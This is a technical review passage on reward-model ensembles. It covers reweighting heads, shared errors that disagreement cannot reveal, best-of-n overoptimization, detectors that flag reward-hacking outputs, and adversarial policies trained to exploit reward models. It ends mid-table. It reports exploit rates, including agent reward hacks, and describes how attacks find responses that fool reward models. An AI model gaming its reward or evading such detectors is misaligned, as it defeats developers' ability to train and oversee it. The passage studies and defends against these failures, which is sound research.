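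Lee and colleagues tested whether better weights lead to better text by using the heads to choose among summaries that people had already rated. Choosing at random gives a win rate of 50%.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Equal weights | 61.4% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 60.0% |
| HyRe, 2 labels | 61.7% |
| HyRe, 4 labels | 62.4% |
| HyRe, 8 labels | 63.1% |
| HyRe, 16 labels | 63.5% |

Using sixteen labels improved the results by about two percentage points, but using one label made the choice slightly worse. The test is a mild form of best-of-n, because the summaries already existed and nobody trained a policy to exploit the reward. The result doesn't show that reweighting would resist stronger optimization.

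### The gap to the best possible weights

For the Gemma 2 model, the best possible weights scored 93.1%, and weights chosen using ten labels scored 89.7%. Taken at face value, the 3.4-point gap means that the ensemble contained a better reward than the one found using ten labels. The remaining 6.9% are errors that no weighting of these heads would remove, so reducing them would require different heads or corrections to the benchmark's labels.

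The 3.4-point gap probably overstates what better selection could achieve, because the best weights were chosen on the test set and may have scored well there partly by chance. If 100 heads all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent mistakes, the highest score on a test of 100 pairs would be about 97%. Real heads share many mistakes, so chance would raise the top score by less.

The same caution applies to the claim that averaging blurs distinct hypotheses, though the mechanism is sound. When one head scores accuracy and another scores length, their average is a blend nobody intended, and it can be worse than either head for a particular purpose. Lee and colleagues showed this with simulated annotators who drew different dividing lines through the same points. The ensemble's average matched the consensus, while individual heads came closer to individual annotators. On RewardBench,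 the best single head also beat weighting the heads equally on all three models, by 2.4 to 4.7 points.

But many of the RewardBench heads were simply bad. The accuracy gap between the best and worst heads on a dataset averaged 73 percentage points. In one set of offensive requests, the best head got every pair right and the worst got every pair wrong. After 20 labels, HyRe's weights were about as spread out as if 43 of the 100 heads had equal weight and the rest had none. HyRe therefore seems to be removing weak heads more than identifying one intended reward. A developer could test this by using general preference labels to remove the weak heads, then checking whether labels from the target distribution still help.

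HyRe also treats heads as separate hypotheses even when many have learned the same rule. Suppose an ensemble has 90 length heads and ten accuracy heads, and on five labels each length head makes three mistakes and each accuracy head makes one. Each accuracy head gets 7.4 times the weight of a length head, but the length heads together still hold 55% of the total. Grouping similar heads before weighting them would reduce this problem.

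*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) fits the weights jointly, which can account for such overlap, and allows negative weights. In a multiple-choice test, a negative weight turned an artificial reward that was right less often than chance into a useful signal. HyRe can only reduce such a reward's influence towards zero. However, the paper used 200 labelled examples. With five, about three in every 100 heads that guessed at random would get every pair wrong, and a method that allows negative weights could wrongly treat the reverse of their guesses as reliable.

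### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting made almost no difference on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of natural changes between training and test data. The datasets cover online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Three scores did not change, and the fourth rose from 30.9 to 31.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that these shifts are structural, so the heads may be unable to express the right behaviour. Alternatively, the heads may all have been about equally good. Finding the best weights on the test data, as Lee and colleagues did for RewardBench, would help distinguish the two explanations.

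On a fifth WILDS dataset, the tumour images of Camelyon17, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%. DivDis reached 90.4% using unlabelled images. The setups differ, but the gap suggests that disagreement training can find useful rules that random priors miss.

If all the heads have collapsed into the same function despite their prior networks, every set of weights gives the same answer. HyRe also can't reverse a wrong choice that every head makes, because its weights are never negative.

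The weights don't show whether any head fits the new labels well, because they depend only on differences between heads. Three heads that make four, four and five mistakes on five labels get the same weights as three that make zero, zero and one. A developer should therefore check how many mistakes the best head makes before trusting the reweighted score. If it fails on most of the new labels, the developer needs new heads or further training. Fine-tuning also overtook HyRe on synthetic data and on Camelyon17 once enough labels were available.

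### When the labels reflect different values

Annotators who are asked for correct answers share a standard, so it is easy to choose between accuracy and length. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and Lee and colleagues tested this case with pairs that Anthropic had collected for each aim.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpful pairs | Accuracy on harmless pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned on helpful pairs | 73.0% | 32.6% |
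| Fine-tuned on harmless pairs | 32.1% | 73.3% |
| Original reward model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe with helpful labels | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe with harmless labels | 64.2% | 57.7% |

Each fine-tuned model scored far below chance on the other aim, so the two sets of labels often favor opposite choices. HyRe improved on the requested aim with a smaller loss on the other, but its improvement was also much smaller. With harmlessness labels, it scored 15.6 points below the model fine-tuned for harmlessness. The ensemble may lack a head close to that reward, or there may have been too few labels to find it.

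The experimenters decided how harmless an assistant should be when they chose which labels to supply. Pooling everyone's labels doesn't avoid this choice, because HyRe then favours the majority, and more strongly as labels accumulate. If 60% of annotators want one reward and 40% want its opposite, 10 typical labels give the majority's head 88% of the weight, and 20 give it 98%.

Separate weights for each person avoid this, and they can be found from a few labels. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) builds each user's reward from a shared set of reward functions, and trains both the functions and the starting weights so that a handful of examples is enough to adapt the weights to a user. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) inferred how two personas weighed 29 rewards for summaries, then trained a policy on each set of weights. Each persona, judging by its own standards, preferred its own policy to both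 the other persona's and one trained with equal weights.

These methods identify a person's values well enough for a system to act on them, but they don't determine whether it should act on them. Lee and colleagues warn that a user could supply labels that steer the reward towards harmful preferences, and suggest filtering the labels and restricting what feedback can change. A developer who takes these steps applies a standard that doesn't come from the user's labels.

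## What disagreement measures and what it misses

Choosing or reweighting heads cannot correct a mistake they all make, and disagreement does not show where such mistakes are. Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyze this limit mathematically in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They separate the error that an ensemble's members share from the errors that differ between members, then work out how each affects the average score, the disagreement and the response that best-of-n sampling selects.

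### Shared and individual error

Suppose an ensemble has J members whose scores are on a common scale. Member j's score for response y to prompt x is

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + c(x,y) + u_j(x,y)$$

Here q is the true quality of the response, and b_j is an offset that member j adds to its score for every response to the prompt. The error c is shared by all members, while u_j is specific to member j. If every member rewards length, c is high for a long wrong answer. If only member 3 rewards exclamation marks, that error is part of u_3.

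Assume for now that the offsets are zero, and that c and the individual errors are independent and average zero over the candidate responses. Averaging the scores shrinks the individual errors but leaves c as it was, so the error of the mean score has variance

$$v = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Afrin and Shihab define disagreement, D, as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean removes both q and c, which leaves

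$$E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

If each member's total error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the shared error has variance ρσ² and each member's individual error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The table applies the formulas to five members (J = 5) with σ² = 1. Its last column gives J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of members with independent errors whose average would be as reliable as the ensemble's.

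| Error correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

The two variances in each row add up to σ², so an engineer who knew σ² could infer a large shared error from low disagreement. Measuring σ², though, requires knowing the true quality. Five more accurate members, with σ² = 0.25 and a correlation of 0.2, also have an expected disagreement of 0.16, but the error of their mean has a variance of only 0.09.

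### Why the scores can't reveal the shared error

Suppose five members score a response at 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. They are all nearly right if its true quality is 4, but they all overrate it by about three points if its true quality is 1. The scores are the same in both cases, so their mean, minimum, variance and anything else computed from them are also the same.

Looking at many responses doesn't separate true quality from shared error. Afrin and Shihab take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the candidates for a prompt, add it to the true quality q and subtract it from the shared error c. Every score stays the same, because (q + h) + (c − h) = q + c. To separate quality from error, an engineer needs either an outside measure of quality, such as human labels or a program that checks answers, or an assumption about how the errors are structured.

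Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four language models from different families was unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, and an inspection confirmed four of the six as real errors. On one question, all four models followed the same convention and gave an enthalpy in kilojoules per mole, when the reference answer was in kilojoules per gram.

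Larger panels also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine language-model judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one leaderboard and found that every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

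Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in judging preference pairs, a task closer to what a reward model does. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Using several providers didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

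These were prompted judges that cast votes, so their correlations may not carry over to trained reward models. One comparison is still relevant to standard ensembles. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to the panel was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge.

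### What best-of-n sampling can exploit

A small shared error may not matter for a typical response, but best-of-n sampling searches for responses with unusually high scores. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on the damage. If the system samples K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score, then on average that score exceeds the response's true quality by at most

$$\bar{b}(x) + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

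where b̄ is the average of the members' offsets for the prompt. They also bound the regret, which is how much better the best candidate was than the chosen one. Its expected value is at most twice the search term, 2√(2v log K).

The table gives the search term for the same five members and 100 candidates. For comparison, it gives the exact averages in a simple case where true quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, quality has variance 1, and the offsets are zero.

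| | Error correlation 0.2 | Error correlation 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search term, the limit on overstatement | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Average overstatement in the simple case | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Limit on regret | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Average regret in the simple case | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The limits rank the two ensembles correctly but are poor forecasts, especially of regret. In Afrin and Shihab's 120 simulated settings, average regret never exceeded 12% of its limit. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the search term by only 1.4, while raising the error correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies it by 1.5.

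The gold reward doesn't fall in the simple case, because independent errors only make selection less effective. It falls only if the errors are largest on bad responses, as when every member rewards padding. The limits cover this case too, since they don't require the errors to be independent of quality.

They do require large errors to be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. Knowing the variance isn't enough to establish this. For example, if errors follow an exponential distribution with a variance of 1, the largest of 100 averages 4.2 above the mean and the largest of 10,000 averages 8.8. The formula gives 3.0 and 4.3.

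Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the tails of real reward models' score distributions. They used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the rewards were roughly normally distributed. A smaller reward model's scores for random strings of tokens were also roughly normal, but Starling's results on such strings were ambiguous. These findings are mildly reassuring, although Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards and had to infer the errors, and both reward models are old.

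They also proved that selecting for high scores can fail when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under an exponential distribution. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually produces responses that are no better than average. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out, because a policy can gain an enormous proxy reward from rare extreme responses while staying close to the starting model.

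The limits also assume that the errors behave the same way throughout the search. Later candidates may depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and stay as rare as before, given everything already tried. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition because it moves the policy towards responses on which the reward model is wrong. The bound therefore suits best-of-n sampling from a fixed model much better than it suits a policy in training.

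### Offsets and scales

An offset raises or lowers all of a member's scores for a prompt equally, so it doesn't change which response wins. But it can greatly increase disagreement. If five members have offsets of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for a prompt, their disagreement is 2 even when they make no other errors. Prompt offsets explain why most of the spread among the ten heads disappeared when Banerjee and colleagues compared two answers to the same prompt. An engineer can remove the offsets by subtracting each member's average score over many responses to the prompt.

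Some offsets apply only to certain kinds of response, and these do affect which response is chosen. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) describes preference data in which annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. A reward model could add ten points to every helpful answer and subtract ten from every refusal without changing its Bradley–Terry loss. The policy would then hardly ever refuse. An ensemble disagrees about this only if its members learn different reward gaps between helpful answers and refusals.

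Members' scores may also differ in scale. Suppose each of five members' scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first member and 1 for the others. A response that all five place one standard deviation above average gets scores of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The variance of these scores is about 13, although the members agree completely, and the first member's score dominates the mean.

Afrin and Shihab therefore subtract each member's average score and divide by a scale factor such as the standard deviation. They estimate both on calibration data that they don't use for searching, training or testing. This works only if a one-point difference means the same thing throughout a member's range. If a member's scores bunch together near the top, an engineer has to fit a curve from its scores to a common measure of quality. Converting scores to ranks doesn't help, because it discards whether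 the gap between first and second place was tiny or huge. Calibration over a whole dataset also doesn't remove the prompt offsets.

### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested their theory on existing reward models from the DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral families. Two small language models each wrote 32 candidate responses for each of 200 test prompts, and a separate Llama-based reward model measured their quality. The table compares a single DeBERTa reward model with a panel of four drawn from all three families.

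| Model writing the candidates | Members | Variance of the mean's error | Effective members | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM2, 360M | 1 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 4 | 1.09 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 1 | 2.07 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 4 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The panel of four reward models was equivalent to about one and a half models. Compared with a single reward model, it reduced overstatement by a third or more but regret by only 10% to 16%. The number of models may not explain the whole improvement, because the panel also included larger and possibly better models than the single one.

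A later test avoided this problem by trying all 31 combinations of five reward models on grade-school math questions, whose answers a program can check. The candidate answers came from SmolLM2, which gets only about 3% of such questions right. The ensemble of all five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

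Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. The plain average of five members picked a correct one on 12 problems, the best single member did so on nine, and the three most successful ways of combining the scores each did so on 13. One of those three takes the lowest of the members' scores, and another subtracts a penalty for disagreement. A difference of one problem is too small to show whether either beats a plain average. All of these methods failed to pick a correct candidate on most of the 44 problems, even though the panel covered three model families.

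The formula for disagreement roughly fit the data. For a pair of reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated an error variance of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.65. The formula then predicts a disagreement of 0.147, and they measured 0.176. The gap could come from a difference between the two models' offsets, which would raise the measured value, or from the formula's assumption of equal variances, which may be wrong.

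All estimates of shared error depend on an outside measure of quality, which has errors too. If a stronger judge stands in for true quality, its mistakes enter every member's estimated error and look exactly like shared error. In a simulation where the true variance of the ensemble mean's error was 0.625, a judge with an error variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two judges with independent errors can cancel this effect, and in the simulation it brought the estimate back to 0.623.

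Finding two such judges is hard. Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model as measures of quality. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where reward models are most needed. Estimated regret on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 using one model and 7.3 using the other.

They also tried to use the theory to guarantee a limit on error for the mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of checked answers, all 855 limits they calculated were as large as the scoring scale allowed, so none ruled out any level of error. A useful limit would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

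### When members are trained to disagree

If each member's error variance σ² is held constant, lowering the correlation between members' errors raises disagreement and makes the average more accurate. But disagreement training does not hold σ² constant. Suppose five members start with σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so the shared error has a variance of 0.8 and the individual errors have a variance of 0.2. If training raises the individual variance to 0.8 and leaves the shared error unchanged, disagreement rises from 0.16 to 0.64, but the error variance of the mean also rises, from 0.84 to 0.96. An ensemble with σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.2 has the same disagreement of 0.64, but the error variance of its mean is only 0.36.

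The correlation between members also falls in this example, from 0.8 to 0.5, so a lower correlation doesn't prove progress either. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

Making an ensemble's members more accurate may help more than making their errors differ. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained image classifiers. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but using stronger networks helped much more, even though stronger networks tended to agree with one another.

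Disagreement training also changes how an engineer should read the spread. In a standard ensemble, the spread estimates how much the score depends on the random seed, which is only part of the uncertainty, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position*. They trained neural networks to fit a curve with a steep, wavy section. All the networks missed the waves in a similar way, so the ensemble reported low uncertainty where it was wrong. It also underestimated how much the predictions would change with a new training sample, because all its members had trained on the same one. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as a lower bound.

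The spread of a disagreement-trained ensemble isn't even a lower bound, because the loss can create differences that ordinary training would never produce. Two ACE heads may disagree on 10% of the target pairs simply because the developer set the bound at 10%. Pagliardini and colleagues designed D-BAT to spread its members across all the functions that fit the labels. That spread is meant to show what the labels permit, and it doesn't measure how likely each possibility is.

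Disagreement training can help an ensemble detect exploitable outputs. If five members all reward length and overrate a long wrong answer by two points, their mean is two points too high and their disagreement is zero. If disagreement training stops one member from relying on length, so that it scores the answer correctly, the errors become 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. The mean is still 1.6 points too high, but disagreement rises to 0.64. Part of the shared error has become individual error, so the ensemble can now flag the response. Averaging removes only a fifth of the overestimate, so most of the benefit depends on someone noticing the disagreement.

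The alarm doesn't show who is right. The same five scores would result if the answer deserved its high score and the fifth member underrated it by two points. That is the identification limit again, and a few labels can settle the matter. Lee and colleagues give a formula for how many labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ:

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

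Δ is the difference in error rate between the two best heads. Suppose two heads conflict on 10% of pairs, and the same head is right every time. With randomly chosen pairs, Δ is 0.1, and reaching 95% confidence takes up to 876 labels. With labels only on the conflicting pairs, Δ is 1, and nine labels are enough. Disagreement training can thus greatly reduce the number of labels needed from an outside measure of quality, provided that the training has produced a head that avoids the shared error.

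### Can a large enough ensemble solve the problem?

A result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues seems to conflict with the above. They prove that as the number of reward models n grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on their average approaches that of a policy trained directly on the gold reward. The upper bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound. The proof applies to the best possible policy for a given KL penalty, and it shows why averaging helps.

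It assumes that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution, that their scores are bounded, and that their average over this distribution equals the gold reward for every response, which means the shared error is zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state the last assumption openly and leave systematic errors to future work.

If the members share an error c, their average converges to q + c instead of q, and the policy learns to maximize q + c. The table shows the variance of the mean's error for members with σ² = 1.

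| Members | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

Reward models that differ only in their random seed are unlikely to meet the assumption, because they are trained on the same labels and share those labels' flaws and gaps. In the theorem's terms, they are independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong reward.

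The proof also gives little guidance on how many members are enough. The limit on the gap contains a factor that can be as large as e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest possible score and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With scores between −5 and 5 and λ = 1, this factor can reach about 22,000.

A D-BAT ensemble departs from the assumptions in another way, because its members aren't independent draws. Each new member is trained to disagree with the earlier ones. This can help if the members' individual errors point in opposite directions, since they then cancel faster than independent errors would, and a few members could achieve what otherwise takes many. But even if these errors cancel perfectly, the error that all members share remains in the mean. That error shrinks only if some members stop making it, and with equal weights it shrinks in proportion to how many do.

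## Flagging outputs and acting on the flag

To use an ensemble as a detector, an engineer chooses a statistic that measures disagreement, a threshold above which to flag an output, and an action to take on flagged outputs. The right action depends on why the models disagree. If it is unclear what people want, someone has to decide, and if the output exploits a flaw in a reward model, training has to stop rewarding it.

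### Measuring disagreement on one output

The usual statistic is the standard deviation of the members' scores. For K members with scores r₁ to r_K and mean r̄, *RewardUQ* gives it as

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar{r})^2}$$

and draws an interval from r̄ − βu to r̄ + βu, where the developer chooses β. If the intervals of two responses overlap, the ensemble counts as unsure which is better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the same bounds when collecting preference data.

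This statistic can raise a flag even when all ensemble members agree on which response is better. Suppose five members score response A at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and response B at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both standard deviations are 1.58, so with β = 1 the intervals run from 1.4 to 4.6 and from 0.4 to 3.6. They overlap because of prompt offsets, yet every member scores A exactly one point higher than B. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

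A safer statistic is the share of members that disagree with the majority about whether the output is better than another response to the same prompt. In the example, that share is zero. Prompt offsets and differences in scale do not affect it. However, it treats a lead of 0.01 points like a lead of ten, and with five members it can only be 0%, 20% or 40%. The standard deviation of the leads reflects their size and is also unaffected by the offsets, but the members must share a common scale.

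An ordinary answer from the starting model is probably a better reference for catching exploits than the runner-up in best-of-n sampling. The runner-up may contain the same padding as the winner, so comparing the two would reveal little.

### Thresholds and base rates

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) counts disagreement as high when it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses from the starting policy. If disagreement were normally distributed, about 2.5% of ordinary responses would exceed this threshold. The threshold controls false alarms, but measuring how many exploits the detector catches requires a set of known exploits.

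A fairly accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are exploits, and the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 80 true flags and 495 false ones. If every ensemble member makes the same error on half the exploits, the members don't disagree on those, and the detector catches only 40 exploits, which is 80% of the other half. The table repeats the calculation for a policy that exploits the reward much more often.

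| Share of exploits | Exploits that fool every member | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | Half | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 30% | None | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 30% | Half | 1,200 | 350 | 77% |

Both base rates are plausible. *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding benchmark, reports reward hacks at 0% to 1.4% in one breakdown by model and test outcome, while Gray Swan's rates for agents reached 62.8%. These figures mostly concern exploited code, so they are only a rough guide to exploits of a learned reward. The rate also changes during training, because a policy that finds an exploit will repeat it.

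At the 1% rate, an engineer has to review about seven flagged outputs to find one exploit. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) assumes five minutes per comparison for summaries, and at that pace reviewing all 575 flags takes about 48 hours. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 50 exploits and raises 99 false flags. The looser threshold then finds 30 more exploits but requires 426 more reviews, or about 14 per additional exploit. It is worth using only if missing an exploit is worse than doing those 14 reviews.

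A threshold that suits one detector may not suit another. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested language models as reward-hacking detectors at a common threshold of 0.5, and GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3% of benign responses because its suspicion scores tended to be high. At that rate, the example would produce about 3,500 false flags. Reward ensembles have the same problem, because raising ACE's bound would probably push more of the same outputs over a fixed threshold.

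*RewardUQ* suggests the useful check of counting labelled pairs that the ensemble ranks wrongly even though the two responses' intervals don't overlap. A disagreement detector misses these confident errors. As with held-out accuracy, a low count on ordinary preference data is only weak reassurance.

### Matching the action to the cause

A developer can ask a person about a flagged output, withhold its reward, or add it to the reward model's training data.

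| Action | If the output is ambiguous | If the output is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Suits it well, since the answer helps choose between rewards | Confirms the exploit, unless it fools the person too |
| Withhold the reward | The policy may lose a good response | Suits it well, since the policy gains nothing by repeating it |
| Add it to training as a bad response | May teach the wrong reward | Suits it well once someone has confirmed the exploit |

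The flag doesn't reveal the cause, so a cautious developer could withhold the reward for all flagged outputs, have people label a sample, and add only the labelled cases to training.

Dropping a flagged response from the batch has a different effect from setting its reward to zero. Some reinforcement learning algorithms calculate a response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from its own reward. Suppose four responses score 5, 3, 3 and 3, and the detector flags the first. Its normal advantage is 5 − 3 = 2, so training makes it more likely. If the developer sets its reward to zero, its advantage becomes −3, and training makes it less likely. If the developer drops it, the other three each have an advantage of zero, so they don't change the policy. Dropping is more appropriate for an ambiguous response, while a negative advantage suits a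 confirmed exploit. A softer option is to subtract a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from the reward.

Removing flagged outputs can also raise the share of remaining exploits that fool every member. In the example where half of the exploits fool every member, discarding the 535 flagged outputs leaves 60 exploits, 50 of which fool every member, so their share rises from 50% to 83%. Afrin and Shihab make the general point that filtering can remove difficult cases and keep the confident, shared mistakes.

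Some detectors don't rely on disagreement. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an auditor on a reward model's internal representations and uses its output to gate the reward. The test set contained 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high proxy rewards. The proxy reward averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The auditor separated them much more clearly, giving the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine and the exploits 0.21. However, half of the test set was exploits, so the share of correct flags would probably be lower in ordinary use.

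### Asking about the disagreements

Using disagreement between reward models to choose what to ask people is an old idea. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people compared pairs of short video clips of an agent. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which three reward predictors disagreed most.

The same paper compared selection by disagreement with random selection, using artificial labels generated from the true reward. The simulated robotics tasks used 700 labels and five runs, and the Atari games used 5,500 labels and three runs. Selecting by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, and Gleave and Irving summarize the results as an improvement in about three quarters of them. The 2017 paper describes the method as a crude approximation of the ideal, which is to ask the question whose answer has the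 highest expected value. Predictors can disagree about a pair even when the answer would not affect what the agent should do.

The timing of queries also mattered. Reward predictors trained only on comparisons from the start of training captured only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so its rallies were very long.

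Gleave and Irving tried the same approach on language. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, each with a new random final layer and its own resampling of the data. For each label, they drew 16 pairs of summaries and chose the pair on which the copies' predicted preferences varied most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen pairs. Two other selection methods also failed to beat random choice.

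They then checked whether the disagreement itself was the problem. They replaced the annotators with a model trained on all the human labels, so they knew the correct preference probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. With a correlation that weak, and assuming error and disagreement follow a joint normal distribution, flagging the 5% of pairs with the most disagreement would catch only about a quarter of the worst 1% of errors, compared with 80% in the invented example.

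Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. If so, disagreement training might help, but they didn't test this. They also studied only summarization and chose from existing pairs, whereas newly written pairs might have been more informative.

Later results on selecting data are mixed, and they use other measures of uncertainty:

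- Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. This gave almost no improvement over random choice in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.
- *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) trained on human-labelled pairs from the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in preference. The result beat training on all the pairs by 0.5 to 1.8 points on three scores.
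- *LEMUR* (2026) found a modest gain in simulated control tasks, where it mattered more how much behaviour each question covered.

The evidence is better when a stronger judge's answer directly replaces the suspect score. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that compares two responses and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is. They sent the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate judge, and compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

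| Share of RewardBench pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge gave most of the benefit of sending them all. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so this saved a smaller share of the time than of the calls. When Xu and colleagues used the system to train a policy, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8% with about 18% of pairs sent to the judge. It was 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% without the judge.

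This is easier than the task in Gleave and Irving's experiment, because the judge only has to correct the flagged pair, whereas each of their labels had to improve the reward model's judgment of other pairs. The uncertainty estimates here came from a single model, so the result supports asking about uncertain cases but doesn't show that ensemble disagreement finds them.

A small gap between two scores is a worse signal for flagging outputs than disagreement is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), sending small-gap cases to a better judge captured 5% of the possible gain. Choosing cases by the width of the confidence intervals the first judge gave captured 26%, and choosing them by disagreement between repeated samples from that judge did about as well.

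### Searching for exploits and training on them

Bukharin and colleagues don't wait for exploits to appear. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a second policy to attack a reward model. With both reward models' scores normalized, the attacking policy maximizes

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

as long as the target's score r₁ exceeds its average for the starting policy's responses to the prompt. Here r₂ is another reward model's score and λ is 8, 10 or 12.

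The large weight matters because an attacker that maximizes only the difference in scores can find good responses. Scores of 4 and 1 differ by three points, as do scores of 1 and −2, but both models give the first response a positive score. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is −6 for the first response and 21 for the second. Bukharin and colleagues keep only responses that the target scores above average and on which disagreement exceeds 1.96 standard deviations.

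They first tested the attack on reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model with different data orders. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average but the response's gold reward was in roughly the bottom 2.5% for ordinary responses. The success rate on training prompts was 93%, but it fell to 73% without the filter and to 16% without the unequal weights. So even when an attacker searches for disagreement, most of what it finds may not be a serious exploit.

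Next they attacked three large reward models that scored well on RewardBench. The table gives the share of attacks in which the target preferred the attacking response and the evaluator preferred an ordinary one. The last column gives the results for a policy that simply trained against the target for too long.

| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, judged by people |
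|---|---:|---:|---:|
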